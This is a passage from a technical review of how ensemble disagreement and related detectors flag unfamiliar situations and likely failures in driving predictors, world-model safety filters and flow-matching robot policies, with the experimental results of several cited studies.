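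The real detectors also had similar accuracy but different average errors. With new exits, the GAN discriminator was right 84.5% of the time and the error classifier 85%, only slightly more often than the ensemble, but the classifier's average error was about half the ensemble's. The ensemble averaged 0.47 metres more error than the planner. If its correct choices were on balance no worse than the planner, the 17% that were wrong must account for all of that excess, and would have averaged at least 2.8 metres more error than the planner. With added noise, the same calculation gives 6.8 metres, so the ensemble's members apparently agreed on predictions about as bad as the network's average.

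On new maps the network's error was smaller, so a missed switch added less error. The ensemble was right 82% of the time, which was enough to bring the error down to 0.94 metres, compared with 1.06 metres for the planner.

The choice between the ensemble switch and the planner also depends on how often conditions change. On the familiar traffic of the first experiment, the ensemble switch had an error of 0.55 metres and the planner 0.72. The ensemble switch therefore has the lower average error overall as long as fewer than about 27% of predictions involve the new exits. For noise, the threshold is 26%. Most cars would be well below both thresholds, but average error is a poor guide to safety if the accidents come from the few predictions that are many metres wrong.

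### Why the members agreed

On the new exits, the network often predicted a sharp turn towards the exit it had seen in training, or a path straight through an obstacle. Sun and colleagues report that ensemble members sometimes agreed on such errors and disagreed on predictions that were fine. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is biased towards similar solutions, so the networks end up too similar even when they start from different weights and see the examples in different orders.

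This explanation is plausible and resembles the desk-lamp shortcut. If all training vehicles take one exit, a network can always head there without being penalized in training. But Sun and colleagues did not test the explanation. They could have, for example, made the ensemble members differ in some other way and checked whether the members then disagreed on the bad predictions.

The disagreement score could also be at fault. Sun and colleagues tried several distance measures and kept the one that worked best, but warn that the results are "very sensitive to the choice of a metric". They advise others to try different metrics and ways of making the ensemble members diverse, and describe their own ensemble as a starting point.

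A weakness of D_end is that it depends on the road's direction relative to the coordinate axes. Suppose the five end points are spread along a straight road. If the road runs parallel to the x-axis, the score is the full variance along the road. If it runs at 45 degrees to the axes, each coordinate has half of that variance, so the score is half as large. Unless the axes turn with the road, the same disagreement can set off the alarm on one street and not on another.

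### Judging the prediction instead of the input

The error classifier did well even though it learned only from familiar traffic. Sun and colleagues labelled a training prediction as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The classifier learned to recognize bad predictions from the scene, the vehicle's past motion and the predicted path. The network had failed often enough in training to provide examples, such as predicting that a car waiting at a stop sign would drive on.

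Sun and colleagues think the classifier learned signs of a wrong path, such as leaving the road, that are as useful on a new map as on an old one. This would also explain why its main weakness is wrong but plausible paths, which show no such signs. With added noise, the classifier was right 99% of the time and its error almost equalled the planner's, so it probably switched to the planner nearly every time.

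The classifier learned from labelled errors and does not measure whether an input is unfamiliar, so its success supports the view that a robot needs warning of its own errors more than of new scenes. Those labels also gave it an advantage over the ensemble, whose disagreement score used labels only to set its threshold.

The online check had the lowest errors in the table, but only after 30 steps, the full length of the prediction. By then the vehicle has already done what the system was supposed to predict, so its 100% accuracy is not surprising. With 5 steps, the check is early enough to be useful, but it was less accurate, and its errors were higher than the classifier's under all three changes. Sun and colleagues recommend that everyone have an online check as a fallback, along with a detector that reacts sooner.

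More recently, Guo and Su (2025) tried to shorten this delay in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*. They started from CUSUM, a standard method that adds up evidence of unusually large errors over time and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. They found that prediction errors tend to fall into a low group and a high group, depending on the driving context. Their version identifies the current group and adapts the threshold to it, which reduced both detection delay and false alarms on large sets of recorded traffic.

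### Using disagreement to choose a plan

Sun and colleagues measured prediction errors and did not study how a car would drive on the predictions. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, had already used an ensemble to drive a simulated car. In their method, *robust imitative planning*, each member k estimates log q_k(y|x), the log-likelihood that an expert driver in scene x would follow plan y. The disagreement about a plan is the variance of these scores:

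$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

The most cautious version of the method chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest:

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\ \min_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid y)\big]$$

The last term rewards plans that end near the goal 𝒢. A milder version uses the average over members instead of the minimum.

Suppose two plans end equally near the goal, and three ensemble members score overtaking at −1, −1 and −7 and braking at −4, −4 and −4. The milder version compares averages, −3 for overtaking and −4 for braking, so it overtakes. The cautious version compares lowest scores, −7 for overtaking and −4 for braking, so it brakes. The disagreement u is 8 for overtaking and 0 for braking. Since each plan has its own disagreement score, a car in an unfamiliar scene can still look for a plan that all members score acceptably. This does not protect the car if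 all members give a high score to a plan that ends in a crash.

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained on one town and tested on road layouts that town did not contain. The table shows the share of trips on which the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
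|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The highest-score version is a useful control because it also has several networks but relies on the most optimistic one. It did no better than a single model overall, so the improvement came from how the method combines the scores. The average did about as well as the minimum, which is not very surprising because one member's very low log-likelihood pulls the average down a lot. The standard errors are large, up to 14 points on the unusual turns. The gains on hills and roundabouts are still substantial, although the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout trips.

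On nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, the cautious version also predicted better than a single model. In Boston, the average error of its chosen path was 3.29 metres, compared with 3.64 for the single model. Filos and colleagues did not control how this dataset was divided, so they do not claim that the test scenes were out of distribution.

Filos and colleagues also tested whether disagreement warns of crashes. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before it. Variance across ensemble members gave useful warning, while the likelihood from a single model did not. Sun and colleagues' result was less favourable, but they measured the distance between predicted end points for another vehicle, whereas Filos and colleagues measured disagreement about how good the car's own plan was.

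In an extended version, the car queries an expert, CARLA's autopilot, whenever u exceeds a threshold, and then trains on the expert's answer. On the tasks where the original method had done worst, the success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many demonstrations and is prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training erases old skills. Such forgetting is one cause of drift, so a car that retrains every time u exceeds the threshold may repair one part of its representation and damage another.

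*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (May 2026) develops the same idea for a car that learns by trial and error. The paper measures disagreement as the average distance between the ensemble members' predicted distributions of future reward. The members share an encoder to save computation, so they can't disagree about anything the encoder has discarded. This saving matters in practice. *Mimir* (2025) criticizes robust imitative planning because training several models makes it much more expensive to deploy.

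### Switching controllers when a pedestrian behaves strangely

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, switched a simulated car between two controllers based on the disagreement among ten small networks. Each network predicts a pedestrian's next position from the previous 14 positions. The disagreement score is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the ten predictions, which is their variance in the direction where they spread out most. Unlike D_end, this score does not depend on the direction of the coordinate axes.

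If the score is below a threshold, the car avoids the ensemble's average predicted path. If the score is above it, the car ignores the prediction and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 metres per second. Contreras and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction. They held out one data point from each of 100 recorded walks and used the 97th lowest score as the threshold, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 4/101, or about 4%.

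In half of the tests, the pedestrian followed a real recorded walk across the road. In the other half, he followed it for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, which Contreras and colleagues call "insurance fraud". Their adaptive car never hit him, but a car that always relied on the ensemble's predictions did, because they were badly wrong once he started to run. With normal pedestrians, the adaptive car got past in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the car that always relied on the ensemble. A car that always used the cautious controller avoided collisions but consistently failed to reach its goal.

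The alarm went off at 12 of 270 checks on normal pedestrians (4.4%) and at 210 of 230 checks on running ones (91.3%). The 20 misses were the first two checks in each of the ten runs after the pedestrian changed his behaviour. The 91.3% therefore reflects a delay in detection, and would have been higher if the simulations had lasted longer. The car checked about every 0.2 seconds, so the delay was roughly 0.4 seconds. A car at the starting speed of 10 metres per second travels about 4 metres in that time.

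A false-alarm rate of 4.4% per check can still cause frequent interruptions. If the 27 checks in a run were independent, about 70% of normal runs would have at least one false alarm, but successive checks are probably correlated. The car returned to its normal controller when the score fell again, so an unnecessary alarm delayed the trip but did not end it.

Disagreement probably worked better here than in Sun and colleagues' study because the change was much more extreme. The average walker in the data moved at about 1.1 metres per second, so a pedestrian running at 4.5 metres per second gives the networks inputs far outside their training data, where they extrapolate differently. A vehicle approaching an unfamiliar exit may move much like one approaching the familiar exit, at least at first. The test therefore supports using disagreement to detect large changes in behaviour. Disagreement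 could not identify what had changed, but it was still useful because it could trigger the safe controller.

Contreras and colleagues also applied conformal thresholds to Trajectron++, a much larger predictor. The thresholds flagged 91.7% of the running pedestrians and raised false alarms on 13.9% of normal walks. But the score in that test came from several possible futures predicted by a single network, so the result is not evidence about ensembles.

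### Real changes of city and weather

Removing an exit or making a pedestrian run at the car is an obvious change, but ordinary changes are harder to detect. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets for testing uncertainty estimates, includes 600,000 traffic scenes recorded by cars of the Russian company Yandex. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and include rain and snow. The baselines are two versions of robust imitative planning.

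Five-member ensembles predicted paths better than single networks. For one of the two network designs, the error of the best candidate path on shifted scenes fell from 1.08 to 1.01 metres. But the ensembles' uncertainty scores barely distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones. Their AUROCs were 0.521 and 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected by chance and no better than for single networks. *Shifts* suggests that the future is so uncertain in all traffic scenes that a change of city adds little. Single networks also have an uncertainty score, so the score doesn't measure disagreement alone. The result is therefore evidence against overall uncertainty as a sign of shift more than against disagreement itself.

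*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) detected the shift with one pre-trained network instead of an ensemble, reaching an AUROC of 0.710 on the same dataset. The method freezes the network's encoder and trains a new output network to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed past from the first half. Because the car has already observed the second half, it can calculate the prediction's loss immediately. The score is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the last layer's input, which indicates how strongly that input would have to change to fit the observed motion. Using the loss itself as the score gave an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance.

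De Vita and colleagues also tested this method on another dataset, Argoverse, after removing left turns, right turns or high speeds from the training data. They obtained AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79, but the unfamiliar motions often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the Yandex data. A car that raised an alarm only at large gradients would miss these motions. De Vita and colleagues attribute the reversal to poor training after they had removed so much data.

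The score performed better in a driving simulator, where it separated safe trips from trips one second before a collision with an AUROC of at least 0.958 in three types of traffic. Computing it took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step. The simulator tests did not compare it with any method that measures disagreement among neural networks, so it is unclear whether its advantage over deep ensembles on the Yandex data would carry over to crash warnings.

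In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared various uncertainty scores and prediction methods and concluded that uncertainty is promising for detecting failures but should be used with caution. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used the spread of candidate paths to adjust a car's driving in the CARLA simulator, and its driving score rose by 1.7%. Those candidates all come from the same model, so their spread may reflect a choice between two good routes as well as a lack of knowledge.

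Sun and colleagues' comparison now needs repeating with modern predictors. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, still describes the detection of unfamiliar inputs in motion prediction as relatively underexplored. *ControlledShifts* (2026) provides a suitable set of tests. It divides about 45,000 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars so that the test scenes differ from the training scenes in a chosen way. It evaluates four transformer-based predictors with 1.5 to 27 million parameters, but trains each only once per shift. An engineer would have to train several copies of each predictor to find out whether the copies still agree on their worst predictions.

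## Experiments with learned world models and large pre-trained robot policies

An engineer can afford to train several copies of a driving predictor with 27 million parameters. But the networks that now control robot arms have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, and pre-training even two of them separately is usually too expensive. Researchers have therefore built cheaper ensembles by training several small networks on top of one large one or by fine-tuning copies of one pre-trained policy. The members of such an ensemble share much of what they have learned, so they may make the same mistakes.

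### An ensemble on top of a world model

A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. An encoder compresses the camera images into a vector z, the latent state, which is the robot's representation. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from z and the action a. The robot can feed each prediction back into the dynamics network to try out a sequence of actions without moving.

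A world model's predictions can be badly wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car and had it predict what would happen if the car drove into a hazard that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The combination of state and action was unfamiliar, but the predicted latent state looked normal, so a detector that examined only that state would have missed the problem.

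Their ensemble therefore measures disagreement about transitions. After training the world model they froze it, then trained five small networks (ten for the car) to predict the next latent state from z and a. Each network k starts from its own random weights and outputs a Gaussian distribution f_k, with a mean and a variance. The disagreement score is

$$u = H_2\Big(\frac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H_2(f_k),\qquad H_2(p)=-\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

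This is the mutual-information formula with a different entropy, chosen because it has an exact expression for mixtures of Gaussians and needs no sampling. The score, u, measures the gap between the members' means relative to the noise they predict. Suppose two members predict one coordinate with means 2 apart. If both predict a standard deviation of 1, u is 0.38. If both predict 2, u falls to 0.12, although the variance of the means is the same.

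Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on held-out familiar trajectories. For the real robot, they recorded 30 trajectories, found the score that 90% of the steps in each one stayed below, and set the threshold to the 28th lowest of these 30 scores. A new familiar trajectory then has at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps stay below the threshold. A familiar run of 300 steps can therefore contain 30 alarms and still count as normal. They also tried a stricter rule based on the highest score in each trajectory, but noise in the scores raised the threshold so much that the detector missed unfamiliar transitions.

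### Treating the unknown as a failure

An alarm raised when disagreement crosses the threshold may come too late, for example when a block is already falling. Seo and colleagues instead use the score to plan ahead. They start from a *safety filter*, which checks each action a person or policy proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure. The safety value of a state is

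$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose the margin is now 0.9. If the robot pulls a block sideways, the tower will fall whatever it does afterwards, so the value of the next state is −1. If it eases the block back, the next value is 0.7. The value now is then 0.7, so the robot is still safe, but the filter would block the sideways pull and substitute the other action.

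To include uncertainty, the method replaces the margin with

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where ε is the threshold and κ a positive constant. With κ = 1, ε = 1 and u = 1.2, a state with a comfortable margin of 0.8 gets a margin of −0.2. The filter treats it as a failure and steers away from it several steps in advance. If even the safest available action has a score above the threshold, the robot halts and asks for a person.

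### The car, the blocks and the Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues presented the method at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning and reported the following experiments in their May 2025 preprint. The simulated car is a useful first test because its true safety values can be computed exactly. In one version, the training data contained no failures, so the filter had to identify unsafe states from disagreement alone. It misclassified 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 56%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

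In another version, the car had to avoid an obstacle, and the researchers varied how many random drives they added to 1,000 expert ones. With no random drives, the filter that used disagreement had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 84%, while the filter without it had 50%, no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, which brought the unsafe share of the training set to about 9%, both filters reached 97%, so disagreement helped only when examples of failure were scarce.

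This version also produced false alarms. The area outside the training region was safe but unfamiliar, so the filter would have kept the car from escaping there. The researchers manually switched off the penalty in that area, using the car's true position. A home robot couldn't rely on this fix because it has no list of unfamiliar places that are harmless.

In the next, harder task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

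| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Disagreement only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Both, with plain variance as the score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Labels and disagreement each prevented about a third of the failures, and together they prevented half, so they evidently catch different mistakes. The disagreement-only version is an imperfect control because it learned from 1,500 successful runs, while the others learned from 3,000 mixed ones. When the researchers changed the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate fell from 52% without a filter to 49% with labels alone and 22% with both.

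The last row of the table uses the variance of the members' mean predictions, which Seo and colleagues call total uncertainty. This is the plain disagreement score D, computed from members that do not estimate noise. With it, the robot failed slightly less often than with the noise-adjusted score but ran out of time more than three times as often. Contact between blocks is hard to predict even with plenty of data, so a score that ignores expected noise probably raises too many alarms when blocks touch.

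The failure rate also depends on how the robot uses the disagreement score. In one test, the researchers trained a policy on the task and subtracted half of the disagreement from its reward. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and adding the safety filter reduced this to 26%. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, but the filter rules out the risky action whatever the reward.

In the real-arm experiment, the robot played Jenga, pulling a block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data had 720 trajectories, 90 of them failures. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each knocked the tower over. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the filter, compared with 82% with a filter that used only labelled failures. However, because all of these sequences had originally failed, the test could not measure unnecessary interventions, and a filter that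 froze the arm would have had a 0% failure rate.

### What a frozen encoder can hide

All five predictors receive z from the same frozen encoder. If the encoder maps a scene with a hazard and a scene without one to the same z, the two scenes get the same disagreement score, as they would with any shared encoder. Here the encoder also produces the training targets, because the predictors learn to output the next latent state. Training therefore doesn't penalize a predictor for ignoring a hazard that the encoder leaves out.

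How likely this is depends on how the encoder was trained. The encoder in these experiments had to keep enough information for another network to reconstruct the camera images. This encourages it to represent a laptop even if no label mentions laptops, whereas training an encoder only to choose actions does not. But reconstruction rewards getting most of the pixels right, so the encoder could easily lose details that change few pixels, such as a thin charging cable across the robot's path or a little water on the table.

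A laptop that was in every training scene causes no ensemble disagreement, even if the encoder represents it perfectly. The failure classifier doesn't flag coffee over a laptop unless someone labelled that as a failure.

The small networks measure how well the data cover a transition, but Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the large model can still mispredict a well-covered one. As an alternative, they trained several dynamics networks inside the world model. On the car, these kept 92.5% of runs safe, compared with 96.7% for the separate ensemble.

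They also assume that no unknown visual distractions appear during operation, which excludes cases such as the robot seeing a laptop for the first time. The halting rule is meant to handle these cases. In demonstrations, the Jenga robot carried on when the target block had a new colour and halted when the scene looked very different. This is the right behaviour for an octopus-shaped mug, but the demonstrations don't show how often the robot would get it right.

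### How a flow-matching policy produces an action

A world model predicts the consequences of actions, and a *policy* chooses which action to take. Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a large policy that converts camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. These models often produce their actions by *flow matching*, which turns random noise into a movement step by step.

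The policy outputs a chunk of future commands, for example 30 positions of the hand and gripper. It starts with a chunk x₀ of random numbers. At each flow time s between 0 and 1, the network outputs a velocity v_s(x, y), where x is the current chunk and y is the images and the instruction. With a step size of 0.1, the policy adds a tenth of the velocity to x at each step, and after ten steps x is a usable movement.

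To train the network, the engineer takes a demonstrated movement x₁, draws noise x₀ and blends them as x_s = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁. The network learns to output the velocity x₁ − x₀. If the noise for one command is −0.4 and the demonstrated value is 0.6, the blend at s = 0.5 is 0.1 and the target velocity is 1. Different noise can lead to different movements, so one policy can learn to pass a laptop sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

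This ability makes it misleading to compare actions directly. Suppose two identical policies each pass the laptop 10 centimetres to the left half the time and 10 centimetres to the right the other half. If each draws its own noise, their actions are 20 centimetres apart in half of the comparisons, so the average distance is 10 centimetres even though the policies are the same.

### Comparing velocities instead of actions

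Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare the velocities that two policies output at the same half-finished movement. Identical policies then have no disagreement, however many routes they know. The score, *velocity-field disagreement*, rests on an identity for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the movements that two policies produce:

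$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\Vert p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\,\mathbb E_{x_s\sim p^1_s}\big[\lVert u^1_s(x_s,y)-u^2_s(x_s,y)\rVert^2\big]\,ds$$

Here u¹ and u² are the exact velocity fields of the two policies, and p_s is the distribution of half-finished movements at flow time s. The proof has three steps:

- Both policies start from the same noise, so the divergence is zero at s = 0.
- During the flow, the divergence grows at a rate equal to the average product of two differences, one between the velocities and one between the gradients of log p_s.
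- For this way of blending noise and data, the gradient of log p_s(x) is (s u_s(x) − x)/(1 − s). The gradients of the two policies therefore differ by s/(1 − s) times the difference in velocity, which turns the product into a weighted square.

Römer and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over the ten steps. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1, 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.9. If the velocities differed by the same amount at every step, the last step would account for 47% of the score. This emphasis seems right, because the researchers found that differences late in the flow, when little noise is left, are the most informative about failure.

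The average KL divergence between pairs of members is an upper bound on their mutual information. With two members, mutual information can't exceed 1 bit however far apart they are, a limit the average divergence doesn't have. The score is only an approximation, since trained networks do not output exact velocity fields and the sum leaves out the end of the flow, where the weight becomes infinite. It can rank situations, but the threshold for acting on it has to be set from real runs.

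### Does disagreement predict which tasks will fail?

Römer and colleagues built each two-member ensemble by fine-tuning one pre-trained policy twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time. To test the score, they computed it from the first camera images of ten long tasks in a simulated household, then measured how often the policy completed each task. They repeated this over 15 rounds of further training with randomly chosen demonstrations.

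The table gives the rank correlation between low disagreement and success, where 1 means that tasks with lower disagreement always have higher success rates. All three scores compare the same two copies.

| Policy (parameters) | Distance between actions, separate noise | Variance of actions, same noise | Velocity-field disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA (550 million) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
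| X-VLA (900 million) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| FastWAM (6 billion) | −0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Velocity-field disagreement was best for every policy. But starting both copies from the same noise gave much of the improvement over plain action distance, which suggests that plain distance falls short mainly because it counts a choice between good routes as ignorance. FastWAM, which also learns to predict future video, had the weakest correlations. The three policies differ in design as well as size, so this result is not clear evidence that disagreement works less well in larger models.

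Römer and colleagues call this a test of calibration, but a rank correlation, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the values. It is also noisy with ten tasks, and its standard error would be about 0.33 if there were no relation. Averaging over 15 rounds reduces the noise only partly, because every round uses the same tasks.

The set-up may also have made the test easier. The copies initially learned from 30 other tasks plus three of the ten test tasks, included because the policy otherwise failed at all ten. In the early rounds, a score could therefore give good results just by separating the three familiar tasks from the seven unfamiliar ones.

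A separate test changed only the wording of the instructions. For example, "put both moka pots on the stove" became "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". Success rates varied with the wording, and velocity-field disagreement tracked them more closely than the other scores did. Because this policy's success depends on the wording, an alarm can be correct even when the new instruction means the same thing.

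### Choosing what to demonstrate next

A robot can use the same score to choose what a person should teach it, which was the original purpose of query by committee. In SAVE, a method by Römer and colleagues, the robot averages the disagreement over each task's possible starting scenes, then picks tasks at random with probabilities proportional to that average raised to a power τ. With τ = 2.5, a task with twice the disagreement of another is 5.7 times as likely to be picked. Within the picked task, the robot requests a demonstration from the scene with the most disagreement.

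For SmolVLA in simulation, the success rate over the last three rounds was 66% with this method and 53% with randomly chosen demonstrations. Most of the gain came from choosing tasks rather than scenes within them. On a simpler pushing task, where the researchers could run ten repetitions, SAVE reached 59% with velocity-field disagreement and 54% with the same-noise variance. Velocity-field disagreement did better in nine of the ten repetitions.

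On a real arm with three tasks, 150 demonstrations chosen by ensemble disagreement brought average success to 47%, compared with 39% for random selection. Each evaluation had only 30 runs, so this 8-point difference is weaker evidence than the simulation results. But both show that disagreement can locate gaps that more demonstrations of the same kind will fill.

### Warning of failures during a run

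For a robot already at work, the question is whether the current attempt will fail. Römer and colleagues compared velocity-field disagreement with four detectors that need only one policy. Two of these come from FIPER, a failure detector that Römer and others published in 2025:

- *Random network distillation* measures whether an observation is new. An engineer trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations, and its copying error tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones.
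- *Action-chunk entropy* measures how widely the movements of a single policy spread when it starts from different noise.

The experiments tested these scores separately, so the results do not show how well FIPER works as a whole. The third detector, logpZO, also measures novelty. It trains a flow model on observations, maps each new observation back to noise and raises an alarm if the noise is unusually large. The last detector, STAC, checks whether successive plans agree where they overlap in time.

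Each detector's threshold came from successful runs under normal conditions, 20 per task in simulation and 10 on the real arm. One test used 1,800 simulated runs with changes to conditions such as camera angle, lighting, background and layout. SmolVLA succeeded in 49% of them. The other test used 152 runs on a real arm with unfamiliar objects nearby, such as fruit or a pan, and 85 of those runs succeeded.

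| Detector | Simulation: failures caught | Simulation: successes passed | Real arm: failures caught | Real arm: successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 92% | 66% | 60% | 87% |
| Novelty, logpZO | 99% | 37% | 90% | 49% |
| Novelty, random network | 99% | 35% | 98% | 40% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 75% | 75% | 22% | 85% |
| Consistency of plans | 65% | 75% | 4% | 83% |

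The novelty detectors caught nearly all failures but also raised alarms in more than half of the successful runs, because they reacted to the fruit and the new lighting whether or not the policy could handle them. Disagreement between the policies raised far fewer of these false alarms. This is good evidence that disagreement can measure a policy's competence, not just how unfamiliar a scene is.

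With a third test on the pushing task included, disagreement had an average balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO, the next best. Disagreement raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs on average, compared with 58% and 54% for the two novelty detectors. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to failures and successes, so the better detector for a given robot depends on how often it fails and how disruptive an alarm is. At the alarm rates measured on the real arm, if a robot failed in 10 of 100 runs, disagreement would raise 6 correct alarms and about 12 false ones, while logpZO would raise 9 correct alarms and 46 false ones.

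The alarms from disagreement also came later. On the real arm, they came on average at about 51% of the length of the longest run, compared with 14% and 16% for the novelty detectors. On a measure that rewards early detection, disagreement scored 0.58 on the real arm, below logpZO (0.64) and the random network (0.61). Averaged over all three tests, it led on this measure by only about one point. A warning halfway through a delivery may come soon enough to save a laptop, depending on where the laptop is at that point.

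Results also varied between tasks. When the real arm had to put a Lego brick into a drawer and close it, disagreement caught only 30% of failures, and both novelty detectors had a higher balanced accuracy. Pulling a brick off its plate depends on contact and force, which camera images show poorly, so these failures may not have made the two copies disagree. The simulation average excludes the most damaging kind of change, rewording the instructions, which Römer and colleagues left out because the policy succeeded only 6% of the time with reworded instructions.

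### Detectors that use labels or the policy's own confidence

This comparison left out some of the strongest alternatives, including SAFE (Gu et al., 2025), which trains a small classifier on the internal features of a vision-language-action model. Gu and colleagues had found that these features separate successful runs from failed ones, even across tasks. Römer and colleagues excluded SAFE because its classifier needs recorded failures, which can be dangerous and costly to collect on a real robot.

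The exclusion is reasonable for engineers who have no failure data, but it leaves out classifiers trained on labelled errors, one of which beat the ensemble in Sun and colleagues' driving experiments. Seo and colleagues' block experiment suggests that engineers with a few recorded failures can combine the two methods, since labelled failures and disagreement together prevented more failures than either did alone.

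Using a policy's own confidence would take even less computation. Earlier vision-language-action models output actions as discrete tokens and assign each token a probability, which an engineer can recalibrate as for any classifier. A flow-matching policy, however, needs much extra computation to give a probability for its movement.

The language part of SmolVLA still produces token probabilities, and Römer and colleagues tested two scores based on them. Across tasks, failure had a correlation of 0.10 with the entropy of the model's predictions for the images and instruction, and −0.04 with how improbable the instruction was under the model. These weak correlations are not very surprising, because a model can assign a high probability to an instruction without being able to produce the right arm movements.

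### Why copies of one policy disagree, and where they may not

In the linear model, members that start from the same weights and train to convergence are identical. Fine-tuned copies of a robot policy also start from the same weights, yet their disagreement was informative. Policy training stops after a fixed number of steps, 30,000 here, and each copy sees the demonstrations in a different order, so the copies end with somewhat different weights. They presumably disagree less than independently trained policies would, as in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' language models. But the alarm threshold is set using the same pair of copies, so the smaller scale doesn't matter if the ranking stays the same.

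Experiments with cheaper substitutes for the second copy indicate which parts of the network have to differ. All of these were on the real-arm recordings:

| What the policy is compared with | Balanced accuracy | Extra time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Three more fine-tuned copies | 78% | 251 ms |
| One more copy | 73% | 89 ms |
| One more copy, one flow time, one noise sample | 70% | 32 ms |
| The same policy with random noise added to its weights | 68% | 29 ms |

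The policy needs 170 milliseconds per decision and makes about one decision per second, so even the largest ensemble is fast enough here. Adding noise to the policy's weights works nearly as well as training a second copy. Much of the signal may therefore come from how sensitive the movement is to small changes in the weights, and training has probably reduced that sensitivity in familiar situations. With too much noise in the vision-language part, however, balanced accuracy fell below 46%, which is worse than guessing.

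When Römer and colleagues added noise only to the part that generates movements, leaving the vision-language part unchanged, balanced accuracy was at most 62%. In the task-success test, varying only the last layer also worked much worse than fine-tuning a second copy. Both results fit the theory of shared encoders, which predicts that comparing members is more useful if they also process the images differently.

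A second copy can reduce some shared errors, but not those that both copies inherit from the pre-trained policy. If that policy represents a laptop the same way as any other flat object, neither copy is likely to learn the difference unless the fine-tuning demonstrations require it. Going from two copies to four raised balanced accuracy by five points, but all four came from the same pre-trained policy and the same demonstrations. To find out how many errors come from the shared policy, researchers would have to compare these copies with copies of a different pre-trained policy and count the failures on which the copies in each group agree.

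In the pushing task, a policy trained on only 50 demonstrations failed in 80% of runs under conditions that matched its training data. Disagreement caught 38% of those failures. The other 62% were silent because the two ensemble members made the same mistake or differed too little to cross the threshold.

In all of these tests, a run fails only if the robot doesn't complete its instruction. If the instruction is to put a bowl on a plate, the run succeeds once the bowl is there, whatever the robot passed it over on the way. A robot that carried coffee over a keyboard and set it down as instructed would also succeed, and a detector that raised no alarm would be scored as correct.

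## Studies of robots whose representation lacks what the person cares about

To test whether a signal indicates a misaligned representation, researchers have to know whether the representation is misaligned. The simplest way is to cause the misalignment by leaving a feature out of the robot's list and asking people to teach the robot about that feature. Several studies have done this, but instead of ensemble disagreement, they measured how well the robot's existing features explain what the person does.

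### Confidence estimated from a person's behaviour

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, model a person as choosing the trajectory x with probability

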